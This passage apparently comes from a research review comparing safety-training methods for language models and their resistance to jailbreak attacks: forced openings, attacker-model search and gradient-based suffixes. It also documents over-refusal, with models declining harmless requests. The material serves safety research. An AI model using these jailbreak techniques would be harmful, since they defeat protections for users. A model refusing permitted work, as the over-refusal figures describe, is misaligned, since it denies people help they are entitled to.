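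The HumanEval result may partly reflect how Fu and colleagues ran the test. OPSA raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 82.9% to 93.3%, and training on SafeChain raised it to 92.7%. Neither method teaches programming, so the gains more likely came from a change in the form of the answers. The test allowed 4,096 tokens for reasoning and code together, so a model that reasons more briefly will finish more of its programs. For harmless requests, OPSA instructs the teacher to respond "helpfully and directly", which could encourage briefer reasoning. Fu and colleagues do not report the length of the answers, so this explanation is untested.

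### One model before and after training

The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shows both the benefits of OPSA and its worst result on harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Untrained | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 63.0 | 8.75 | 0.25 |
| Harmful answers, StrongReject | 33.3 | 6.60 | 1.28 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 26.18 | 10.23 |
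| Refusals, XSTest | 0.4 | 1.60 | 2.93 |
| Refusals, WildBenign | 0.0 | 7.62 | 20.79 |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90.1 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Accuracy, MATH500 | 91.3 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Accuracy, GPQA | 39.1 | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Accuracy, HumanEval | 70.7 | 62.8 | 76.8 |
| Accuracy, MBPP | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 |

OPSA nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests and reduced harmful answers to disguised requests by four fifths. Its average reasoning score was 72.0%, slightly above the untrained model's 71.4%, but only because gains in programming outweighed losses in mathematics and science.

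After OPSA, the model refused about one in five of the harmless WildBenign requests, nearly three times as many as after ThinkSafe. OPSA still has the higher composite score, 92.9 to 89.9, because harmful answers make up three fifths of it. OPSA reduced harmful answers by 9.9 points more than ThinkSafe did, but the model refused 7.3 points more of the harmless requests. OPSA therefore scores higher whenever harmful answers make up more than about 42% of the composite.

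The composite score can be misleading when a model refuses often. A model that refuses every request scores 60, slightly more than the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scores 59.8. However, the score's weighting has little effect on the five-model comparison. If harmful answers and over-refusal counted equally, OPSA's average lead over ThinkSafe would be 3.8 points instead of 4.0.

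### The rival group's reruns

*EOPSA* reran OPSA and ThinkSafe with the code and settings published by each method's developers. Its researchers had a reason to prefer weak baselines because they were promoting their own method, which had higher average safety and reasoning scores than OPSA on all three models. But they had little reason to favour either OPSA or ThinkSafe over the other, so their results are the most independent comparison of those two methods available.

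They also ran plain self-distillation on as many requests as EOPSA used, and GRPO with the same number of rollouts. The table uses the same metrics as EOPSA's own results, so a higher safety score is better. Over-refusal covers XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless requests. Reasoning covers MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench.

| Model and training | Safety | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
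|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B**, untrained | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 | 2.6 | 60.3 |
| OPSA | 88.7 | 10.6 | 59.9 |
| Plain self-distillation | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 13.4 | 60.0 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 71.4 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 93.0 | 2.8 | 74.1 |
| OPSA | 96.7 | 6.4 | 73.6 |
| Plain self-distillation | 94.2 | 4.0 | 73.9 |
| GRPO | 95.1 | 7.4 | 71.9 |
| **DeepSeek R1-7B**, untrained | 45.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
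| ThinkSafe | 70.4 | 4.2 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 93.4 | 12.6 | 65.7 |
| Plain self-distillation | 75.6 | 5.4 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 8.2 | 65.7 |

OPSA is again safer than ThinkSafe on every model, by 23 points on the DeepSeek model, and the two methods score about the same on reasoning. But OPSA refuses two to four times as many harmless requests. If safety and over-refusal were weighted equally, OPSA's lead would nearly disappear on both Qwen3 models but remain large on the DeepSeek model.

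Off-policy SFT on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety answers written by a larger model, made the models about as safe as OPSA did, or slightly less so. However, over-refusal of harmless requests reached 22.8%, 13.2% and 29.2%, much higher than with OPSA.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The choice of benchmarks explains some of the disagreement about over-refusal. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, OPSA's advantage on harmless requests comes entirely from WildBenign, where it refused 11.3% of requests on average and ThinkSafe refused 17.7%. On XSTest, OPSA refused slightly more, 2.6% against 2.0%. The reruns in *EOPSA* did not include WildBenign, and most of the gap in those results came from OKTest. On Qwen3-1.7B, the only model in both comparisons, both groups found that OPSA refused more harmless requests than ThinkSafe.

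Among the reasoning benchmarks, HumanEval again makes the largest difference. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA's HumanEval lead over ThinkSafe was 14.0 points in the original comparison and 2.7 in the rerun. The untrained model scored 70.7% in one and 86.4% in the other, so the two groups must have run the test quite differently. OPSA's 4.1-point lead on GPQA became a 0.5-point deficit in the rerun.

The two groups probably also trained different versions of ThinkSafe. Lee and colleagues designed it to train small add-on matrices, and the rerun followed their published settings. Fu and colleagues updated every parameter, which they say gives a stronger baseline. Their version was safer, but the original apparently preserves more capability. The next table compares average results on the same five models, using the three harmful-answer tests and the three reasoning tests (GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA) that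 both papers report.

| Method | Parameters trained | Harmful answers after training | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues | Add-on matrices | 29.3% | +0.5 points |
| ThinkSafe, by Fu and colleagues | All | 17.2% | −4.4 points |
| OPSA, by Fu and colleagues | All | 12.5% | −2.1 points |

The two papers tested the models under different conditions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 50.7% on GPQA in one paper and 58.8% in the other. Even so, the choice of which parameters to train seems to affect reasoning at least as much as the choice between ThinkSafe and OPSA. A developer who wants to keep a model's reasoning intact could use ThinkSafe with add-on matrices and accept less safety. OPSA might also preserve more reasoning with add-on matrices, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

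### PolicyAlign, SFT and GRPO

Wu and colleagues compared self-distillation with other methods on ordinary chat models, which do not reason at length before answering. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in percentages. Attack success is the average of four tests, and compliance is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model fully answered. Utility is the average of MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test), GPQA and MATH500. AlphaAlign and NSPO are other forms of reinforcement learning. AlphaAlign rewards the model for reasoning about safety, and NSPO restricts training to changes that should preserve general abilities.

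| Training | Attack success | Compliance | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH500 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 94.4 | 51.7 | 26.3 | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| SFT | 8.0 | 81.6 | 46.0 | 27.8 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| AlphaAlign | 8.0 | 84.0 | 48.4 | 27.3 | 47.6 | 41.1 |
| NSPO | 8.2 | 84.8 | 50.9 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 43.6 |
| GRPO | 7.5 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 27.8 | 52.4 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 51.3 | 28.3 | 54.2 | 44.6 |

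All five methods reduced attack success by about the same amount, which makes their effects on utility easier to compare. SFT lowered utility by nearly six points, mostly in mathematics, while PolicyAlign barely changed it. PolicyAlign's apparent gain of 0.8 points comes from four more correct answers on GPQA and four more on MATH500, so it may be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on other models. SFT lowered utility by 3.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.1 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1.7 on Qwen3-4B. PolicyAlign kept utility within a point of the untrained model's on all three. The gap in compliance with harmless requests was widest on Qwen3-4B, where SFT reduced compliance from 94.8% to 67.2% and PolicyAlign reduced it to 87.6%. In the financial experiment, SFT reduced compliance to 85.6%, while PolicyAlign barely changed it. Models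 trained with PolicyAlign also resisted disguised requests better than those trained with SFT on the same number of examples, whether 500, 1,000 or 2,000.

GRPO preserved utility almost as well as PolicyAlign, although it gives each answer a single grade and uses no teacher probabilities. Both methods train on the model's own fresh answers, so on-policy sampling may explain why they preserved utility. But the SFT answers came from a different model, and training on another model's text can itself damage reasoning, as Lee and colleagues found when they swapped data between model families. Testing SFT on the model's own fixed answers would separate the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues did not do this.

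Results for other kinds of reinforcement learning also suggest that on-policy sampling alone does not preserve capability. AlphaAlign also trains on the model's own answers, yet it lowered utility by 2.7 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. In the *EOPSA* reruns, GRPO lowered reasoning scores by 2.8 points on both Qwen3 models and by 0.9 on the DeepSeek model. On Qwen3-4B it had the lowest reasoning score of any method, below SFT on STAR-1. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, GRPO seriously damaged one model's mathematical ability.

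These GRPO runs used different rewards. Wu and colleagues used a reward model with access to the safety policy. The reruns in *EOPSA* used Llama Guard to score answers to harmful requests and GPT-4o to score answers to harmless ones. Half of the GPT-4o score depended on whether the answer acknowledged that the request might look risky. A model can earn that half by adding a warning, but the over-refusal measure counts the warning against it. The reward may therefore have caused some of GRPO's over-refusal in those tests.

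Training on fresh answers therefore seems compatible with preserving capability, but does not guarantee it. GRPO also did little to preserve compliance with harmless requests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, compliance was 82.0% with GRPO and 81.6% with SFT. PolicyAlign's advantage in compliance probably comes from its teacher, which has the policy in its prompt and can favour a helpful answer at each token.

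### The missing experiment

Fu and colleagues present the comparison with ThinkSafe as a test of on-policy training, because both methods use the model's own text and the same requests. But the methods differ in at least six ways:

| | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | The starting model, once | The current student, throughout training |
| Target at each position | One token from the stored answer | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
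| Loss | SFT, equivalent on average to forward KL | Equal mixture of forward and reverse KL |
| Instruction for harmful requests | Two sentences telling the model to refuse | A strict order to refuse briefly, selected from 30 candidates |
| Instruction for harmless requests | None | Answer completely, without refusing or adding disclaimers |
| Filter | Llama Guard removes unsafe answers | None |

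An experiment to isolate the effect of on-policy sampling would change only the source of the answers and keep everything else in the table the same. OPSA's teacher would write a fixed set of answers, and the student would learn to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on those answers. The OPSA paper doesn't include such a run. Its appendices vary the KL direction, the teacher's instruction and the amount of data, but always train OPSA on fresh rollouts.

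ThinkSafe with KL, the variant that Lee and colleagues tried, comes close to testing whether fresh rollouts improve refusals, but it falls short because it matched full probabilities only on harmless requests and used ordinary SFT for harmful ones.

The same experiment suggests that OPSA's instructions might matter a lot. On the smallest Qwen3 model, on-policy self-distillation with ThinkSafe's instruction scored barely higher on average safety than ThinkSafe itself, whereas Fu and colleagues found a much larger lead for OPSA. This difference doesn't prove that the instructions matter, because the two self-distillation runs also differed in their loss and in which parameters they trained. But when Fu and colleagues tested three instructions, the wording changed the safety score by as much as 20 points, far more than the gap between OPSA and ThinkSafe.

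OPSA's better results on WildBenign could come from its instruction for harmless requests, which ThinkSafe lacks. ThinkSafe could use the same instruction when it generates answers, and a fair comparison would include it in both methods.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* provides better evidence that fresh rollouts help with safety. It compared on-policy and off-policy training with the same teacher and loss, and on-policy training was clearly safer on two of four models. Together, these results suggest that on-policy sampling makes some models safer, but that OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe overstates how much the sampling contributes.

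### Seeds, checkpoints and judges

Fu and colleagues used the same random seed for every OPSA and ThinkSafe run. They repeated each safety test three times and sampled eight answers to each mathematics and science question, which reduces the noise from testing but not from training. Training with another seed might give a noticeably different model. *EOPSA* reports standard deviations for its reruns, but these too come from testing one trained model three times. For Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA, they are 2.5 points for OPSA and 3.6 for ThinkSafe, so the half-point gap between the methods on that test is not evidence that either is better.

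Fu and colleagues chose checkpoints by the same safety scores they report, as they did in their KL comparison. This should inflate both methods' scores, especially if a method's results vary a lot from one pass to the next. They then measured reasoning on the chosen checkpoint, so reasoning played no part in the choice.

In the OPSA study, Llama Guard filtered ThinkSafe's training answers, helped select OPSA's instruction and graded both methods' harmful-answer tests. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute harmfulness rates depend on this classifier. The classifier's mistakes could distort GRPO's results in the *EOPSA* reruns even more, because training directly rewarded answers that Llama Guard classified as safe, and Llama Guard then graded the result.

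Wu and colleagues measured attack success with Qwen3Guard, an Alibaba classifier that had no role in training PolicyAlign. Qwen3Guard is still an automated judge, and refusal rates from different classifiers are not directly comparable. People did not check a sample of the safety grades in any of the three main comparisons.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

A study could settle most of these questions on a few small models. Its design would need to meet these conditions:

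1. Use one teacher for every method, with the same instructions for harmful and harmless requests. Apply the same filter to every method, or none.
2. Test fixed and fresh answers, each with two kinds of target: the teacher's full probabilities, and a single token drawn from them at each position. The four runs separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the target.
3. Include fixed answers that the student's starting model wrote, as well as answers from another model. Otherwise, unfamiliar text could account for the harm from off-policy training.
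4. Train the same set of parameters with each method, and search for a good learning rate for each. Compare the methods at equal levels of safety, because a method can preserve reasoning by changing the model very little.
5. Train each version with at least three random seeds, and report the variation between the trained models.
6. Choose checkpoints on separate requests that do not appear in the final tests.
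7. Grade safety with a classifier that had no role in training or in choosing instructions, and have people check a sample of its decisions.
8. Report harmful answers and over-refusal separately, with more than one set of harmless requests. Count outright refusals and needless warnings separately too.
9. Give the models enough tokens to finish their reasoning, and report answer lengths and the share of answers cut off by the limit.
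10. Report the total computing time, including the time to generate data, and give the cheaper method a chance to use the difference. The extra time that self-distillation took in Lee and colleagues' tests would be enough to regenerate ThinkSafe's data several times.

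## Resistance to jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. The tests of disguised requests in the previous section give every model the same prompts once, but a determined user can try hundreds of prompts, or adjust each one to the model's last answer. Fu and colleagues therefore tested OPSA and ThinkSafe against four kinds of attack, on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench:

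- **Fixed templates.** The software puts each harmful request into 113 framings that people have written for this purpose.
- **A forced opening.** The attacker supplies the first words of the model's output, and the model has to continue from them.
- **Persuasion.** Another language model rewrites the request using five persuasion techniques.
- **Repeated search.** Another language model rewrites the request, sees how the target answered and how a judge scored the answer, and tries again.

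### OPSA and ThinkSafe under attack

The table gives the mean ASR, the percentage of all attempts that drew a harmful answer. In each cell, the first figure is for ThinkSafe and the second for OPSA.

| Model | Templates | Forced opening | Persuasion | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.8 / 9.9 | 5.7 / 2.3 | 5.0 / 6.1 | 25.8 / 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.5 / 12.6 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 6.6 / 2.3 | 22.0 / 17.2 |
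| Qwen3-8B | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.1 / 31.5 | 14.3 / 3.6 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 34.8 / 25.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.8 / 20.9 | 8.2 / 0.4 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 18.0 / 20.5 |
| Average | 14.5 / 15.1 | 6.4 / 1.3 | 6.0 / 5.3 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| Average before training | 47.2 | 36.3 | 16.4 | 42.8 |

OPSA has the lower rate in 13 of the 20 comparisons, with one tie. It does better on every model against a forced opening, but worse on three of the five models under repeated search. Fu and colleagues conclude that OPSA improves robustness on average, and that fully adaptive search remains a limitation.

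OPSA's lower average ASR compared with ThinkSafe comes entirely from the forced-opening attack. Over all four attacks, the mean ASR is 12.2% after ThinkSafe and 10.9% after OPSA, but over the three attacks other than the forced opening, both methods average 14.1%. Both are far better than no safety training.

The attacks were also fairly weak. Only the repeated search adapts to the model under attack. Fu and colleagues ran it with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as both attacker and judge because the larger models normally used would not fit on their hardware. A stronger attacker would probably succeed more often. However, HarmBench's classifier, not Llama Guard, graded the final answers, which removes one source of bias from the main comparison.

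### Average success and behaviours broken at least once

Mean ASR can be very low for a model that is easy to break. With B behaviours and N attempts at each, let s be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The two ways of counting are then

$$\text{mean ASR} = \frac{1}{BN}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{b,i} \qquad\qquad \text{share broken} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max_i s_{b,i}$$

The second is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt worked. Fu and colleagues call it pass@N.

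The two counts differ most for templates, where the model answered each of the 113 prompts three times, giving 339 attempts per behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, the mean ASR was low after both methods, at 1.4% for ThinkSafe and 0.7% for OPSA. However, at least one attempt succeeded for 90.6% of the behaviours (about 144) after ThinkSafe and for 61.6% (about 98) after OPSA, so about 46 more behaviours resisted every attempt after OPSA.

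If each attempt had the same independent 0.7% chance of success, the share of behaviours broken would be 1 − 0.993³³⁹, or 91%. The actual share is 61.6%, so the remaining successes must be concentrated on certain behaviours. A developer could identify these behaviours and add similar requests to the training data.

Mean ASR is the relevant measure for an attacker who tries one template at random, and the share broken is relevant for one who tries every template, which is easy to automate. After OPSA, Qwen3-8B still fails on most behaviours when every template is tried, and the other four models fail on at least 96%.

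The share of behaviours broken can only rise with more attempts, so it is not comparable between attacks with different numbers of attempts. In the final test, the forced opening and the repeated search had three attempts per behaviour, and persuasion had fifteen. Methods can also rank differently on the share broken and on mean ASR. On R1-Distill-1.5B, OPSA raised the mean ASR for templates from 26.1% to 31.5% but lowered the share broken from 100% to 96.9%.

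### Refusal that depends on the first few tokens

The forced-opening result is relevant to a known weakness of safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) argues that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of its answer. This "shallow" alignment makes the model very likely to open with a refusal, but if it gets past the opening without refusing, it continues much as it would have without the training.

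Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, distinguish two abilities that an ordinary safety test doesn't measure separately. Safe entry is the ability to begin an answer with a refusal, and recovery is the ability to switch to a refusal after a compliant opening. A model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary use, even if it would rarely recover from a compliant opening.

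SFT on fixed refusals directly trains a model to begin its response safely, but trains recovery from an unsafe opening only incidentally. In the earlier two-token example, a student that had learned the teacher's first token perfectly still followed "Sure" with "here" 90% of the time. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that, on most of the base models tested, a forced opening raised attack success much more after ordinary SFT than after the paper's own method, which trains the model to take on a safe role.

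On-policy training should help with recovery because the student trains on its own bad openings, and OPSA's results are consistent with this. On R1-Distill-8B, the forced opening succeeded in 26.6% of attempts before training, 8.2% after ThinkSafe and 0.4% after OPSA. On the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, no attempt succeeded after OPSA.

The test by Fu and colleagues cannot show whether a model can still refuse when it is well into a harmful response. They used a single short opening, which only suggested that the model should help, and put it at the start of the model's reasoning rather than its answer. The model then had up to 16,384 tokens in which to start refusing, and the classifier evaluated only the final answer. A model whose refusal depends on, say, the first thirty tokens could pass this test as easily as one that can start refusing at any point. A more informative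 test would use openings of several lengths and place some of them in the answer.

ThinkSafe, an off-policy method, lowered the average success rate of the forced opening from 36.3% to 6.4%, about 85% of the improvement that OPSA achieved. The result therefore also does not show that off-policy training leaves reasoning models with shallow safety alignment.

OPSA may mainly strengthen the early tokens. Fu and colleagues found the largest gaps between teacher and student within the first ten tokens, so the corrections are strongest there. Once the student has learned to open with a refusal, its rollouts contain few bad openings, and it gets little further training in recovering from them.

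### A rerun with a gradient-based attack

*EOPSA* also tests both methods in an appendix, using three attacks on Qwen3-4B with 100 harmful requests. Two of the attacks search repeatedly for a prompt that succeeds, one of them by exploring a branching tree of prompts. The third has access to the model's parameters and uses gradients to find added text that makes the model start with a compliant answer instead of its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack failed.

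| Training | Repeated search | Tree search | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| ThinkSafe | 95 | 90 | 88 |
| STAR-1 | 97 | 100 | 55 |
| OPSA | 98 | 96 | 63 |
| EOPSA | 100 | 100 | 83 |

OPSA did slightly better than ThinkSafe under both searches, but it did worse on three of the five models in the original tests. With 100 requests, a three-point lead is a difference of three requests. The two sets of results give no clear reason to prefer either method against repeated search.

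OPSA resisted the gradient-based attack less often than both ThinkSafe and the untrained model. Off-policy SFT on STAR-1 had the same problem, so the problem is not limited to on-policy training.

One possible explanation is that these models' refusals arise during their reasoning, which the attack makes them skip. The forced opening in OPSA's own test left the reasoning in place, which could be why OPSA did so well there. If so, OPSA's refusals still depend on how the output begins. This is only a conjecture, because *EOPSA* does not report whether the attacked models produced any reasoning. The figures also come from one trained model per method, and the results of this kind of search depend partly on luck. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap to ThinkSafe, and the gap is a reason not to take OPSA's zero rates as evidence of general robustness.

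### Training on the attacks themselves

In OPSA, the student trains on requests as they appear in the dataset. Two newer methods instead give the student jailbreak prompts and show only the teacher the undisguised request. A model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version can then teach itself to refuse both.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, paired with jailbreak versions. In the on-policy run, the student answers the jailbreak version, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the student's starting model, scores each token of that answer while seeing the plain request. For comparison, they ran SFT, training the student to respond to the jailbreak versions with the same teacher's fixed answers to the plain requests. The two runs differ in whose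 answers the student trains on, but also in the form of the loss.

Their test is more demanding than OPSA's. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a new 7-billion-parameter model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it according to how harmful the target's answer was. On 100 other behaviours, the on-policy version resisted about 99% of attacks, averaged over three models.

The size of the improvement over SFT is uncertain because the paper's abstract and introduction give conflicting figures. According to the abstract, the model resisted attacks on 87% of the behaviours after SFT. According to the introduction, the attacks succeeded on 87%, which would mean that the model resisted only 13%. On-policy training did better by 12 points using the abstract's figure, or by 86 using the introduction's. It also largely avoided SFT's capability losses, which reached 28 points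 on MATH-500 in one case.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues go further by renewing the attacks as the model improves. In each round of their method, ASD (adversarial self-distillation), several attacks search for prompts that break the current student. The student answers those prompts, and the teacher, a copy of the student from the start of the round, scores the answers with the plain request in its prompt instead of the attack. In the Llama runs, the teacher's prompt also contained an instruction saying that the request is harmful and must be refused. Only answers that a judge rates as harmful count towards the safety part of the loss. Training on ordinary harmless requests, for which teacher and student have the same prompt, preserves the rest of the student's behaviour.

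They also prove a bound on recovery. Let r_S(w) be the probability that the attacked student eventually refuses after a prefix w, and r_T(w) the same probability for the teacher, which has the plain request. If K(w) is the KL divergence between their continuations, then

$$|r_S(w) - r_T(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so if the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. But K(w) is summed over all the remaining tokens, so a gap of 0.004 nats per token reaches 2 nats over 500 tokens. The bound on the difference is then 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound is also useless where the teacher fails to recover, and the teacher rescue rates in *EOPSA* suggest that this happens often after long unsafe prefixes. The training loss differs from K(w) because it leaves out harmless answers to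 attacks and averages over tokens instead of summing.

The main comparison is with DAT (distributional adversarial training), which also trains on attacks but uses fixed refusals as targets. The table gives percentages on 100 behaviours that did not appear in training. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | Broken by at least one attack | Broken by repeated search | Harmless requests answered |
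|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, untrained | 100 | 92 | 84.0 |
| DAT | 44 | 35 | 50.0 |
| ASD | 14 | 3 | 31.2 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, untrained | 100 | 70 | 80.0 |
| DAT | 47 | 38 | 42.4 |
| ASD | 8 | 0 | 44.0 |

Both methods increase robustness but also cause heavy over-refusal. After ASD, the Qwen model answered fewer than a third of the harmless requests, although its score on general-knowledge questions fell by less than a point. In one case, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it. Part of its robustness may therefore come from treating any alarming word as a reason to refuse.

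To test recovery, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took 59 compliant answers from the untrained Qwen model, forced the trained models to begin with the first few tokens of each, and sampled eight continuations. Without a forced opening, both models almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, DAT no longer refused directly, while ASD still recovered in a substantial share of cases. ASD recovered more often than DAT at every length tested, though the gap narrowed as the opening got longer. Failure to recover did not always lead to a harmful answer, since DAT usually fell into repetition or stopped, and complied only in a minority of cases.

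Of 100,000 answers that the DAT-trained Qwen model gave to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical, so the model had apparently learned a single refusal sentence. In tests on fixed texts, DAT made this stock refusal more likely than in the untrained model and other wordings of a refusal much less likely. ASD made all of them somewhat more likely.

This is the best evidence so far that on-policy self-distillation can deepen refusal beyond its first tokens. It does not isolate the effect of fresh rollouts, because DAT and ASD also differ in their targets and loss. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a matched comparison with fixed rollouts is still necessary. The evidence also comes from a method that deliberately keeps producing bad openings, which OPSA does not do.

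### A safer teacher and a less safe student

Off-policy distillation can make a model easier to jailbreak even when the teacher is safer than the student. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the models on MultiJail, the multilingual set described earlier, and counted every unsafe answer as a successful jailbreak. The teacher's jailbreak success rate was 3.1%.

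| Student | Before | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise on Llama was not statistically significant. The other two rises persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

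Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce one another. Many of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of a sensitive subject rather than plain refusals, and a student that copies these may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where the teacher stops. The student may also copy and amplify the teacher's occasional unsafe answers. Finally, narrow training may make the student forget some of its earlier safety training, along with other abilities; accuracy on GSM8K fell by five to eight points.

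They tested only the first explanation directly. A judge model classified 33% of the teacher's answers as borderline and 57% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made the Llama and Qwen models safer than they were originally, but Gemma still became less safe. All three models also got worse at mathematics, as before. Borderline answers therefore explain much, but not all, of the damage to safety, and they do not explain the damage to reasoning.

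The study has no on-policy run, so it cannot show that fresh rollouts would have avoided the problem. Training on fixed answers is not enough to cause it, since the off-policy version of multilingual self-distillation reduced failures on the same test for all four models. Matching the teacher's full probabilities may not fix it, since Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which doing so weakened safety even more than training on the teacher's text.

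## Resistance to later fine-tuning

People who download an open model often fine-tune it again, for example to improve its mathematics or to teach it about a company's products. This training can weaken the model's refusals even when none of the new data concern safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. According to the summary in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), it found that both adversarially chosen examples and ordinary instruction data weaken refusals. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved.

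This raises two questions about on-policy self-distillation. The first is whether safety that a model learned on-policy survives later fine-tuning better than safety it learned from fixed answers. The second is whether later fine-tuning damages existing safety less when the model writes its own training data.

### A teacher made safe in pretraining

The most direct evidence on the first question comes from *Can Native Safety Travel?*, which tests whether a model with ordinary pretraining can acquire the same lasting safety as its teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, which learned safety during pretraining. SafeLM's developers rated web pages for risk, rewrote the moderately unsafe ones as safe text, and turned the worst into refusals and educational articles.

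The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B. In the on-policy run, it generated two continuations of up to 256 tokens for each prompt from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM supplied the target probabilities. The loss gave 70% of its weight to a reverse KL over the student's 16 most likely tokens and 30% to SFT on chat and safety data. The SFT was included because SafeLM is a base model that has not learned to follow instructions. As a result, the on-policy student also learned some of its refusals from fixed answers.

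The researchers then trained every model for one pass on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{after}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}$$

The table gives averages over the four sets. Capability is the average accuracy on four general benchmarks before the GSM8K training.

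| Model and safety training | ASR before | ASR after | ΔASR | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety training added | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.2% |
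| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.1% |

After the GSM8K training, SafeLM's off-policy student gave harmful answers three times as often as its on-policy student, and was slightly less safe than the model with ordinary safety training. The two students had been almost equally safe before the GSM8K training, so an ordinary safety test at that point would not have shown this difference.

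The on-policy student was safer on all four sets, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. The largest gap was 18 points, on TDC. Every TDC score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests the set has 50 requests, so the gap may be only nine answers. The results are single figures without error bars. The two runs differed in their loss as well as in whose text they used, since the off-policy run used forward KL. The researchers also do not compare how much mathematics each student learned from GSM8K, and a student that learned less might have kept more of its safety.

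For two larger Llama students, on-policy distillation was compared only with ordinary safety training. On Llama-3.2-3B, ASR rose by 9.9 points with on-policy distillation and 18.2 with ordinary safety training. On Llama-3-8B, it rose by 11.4 and 16.2 points. These students split text into different tokens from SafeLM, so matching stretches of text first had to be aligned. Training on the student's own text helps little if the teacher's corrections are applied to the wrong tokens. With a cruder method that was equally on-policy but paired tokens by position, ASR rose by 22.5 points on the smaller model.

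The SFT part of the loss also helped. Removing it on Llama-3.2-3B raised ΔASR from 9.9 to 13.5 points, so the most durable student came from a mixture of on-policy and off-policy training.

Another test replaced part of the GSM8K data with unsafe questions and answers, then measured ASR on 500 further unsafe questions. With no unsafe data, ASR was 21.4% for the on-policy SmolLM2 student and 38.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. With 10% unsafe data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards they were about the same. SafeLM's ASR was still 23.2% with 20% unsafe data. On-policy distillation passed on only part of SafeLM's resistance, and that part gave little protection against deliberate training on harmful answers.

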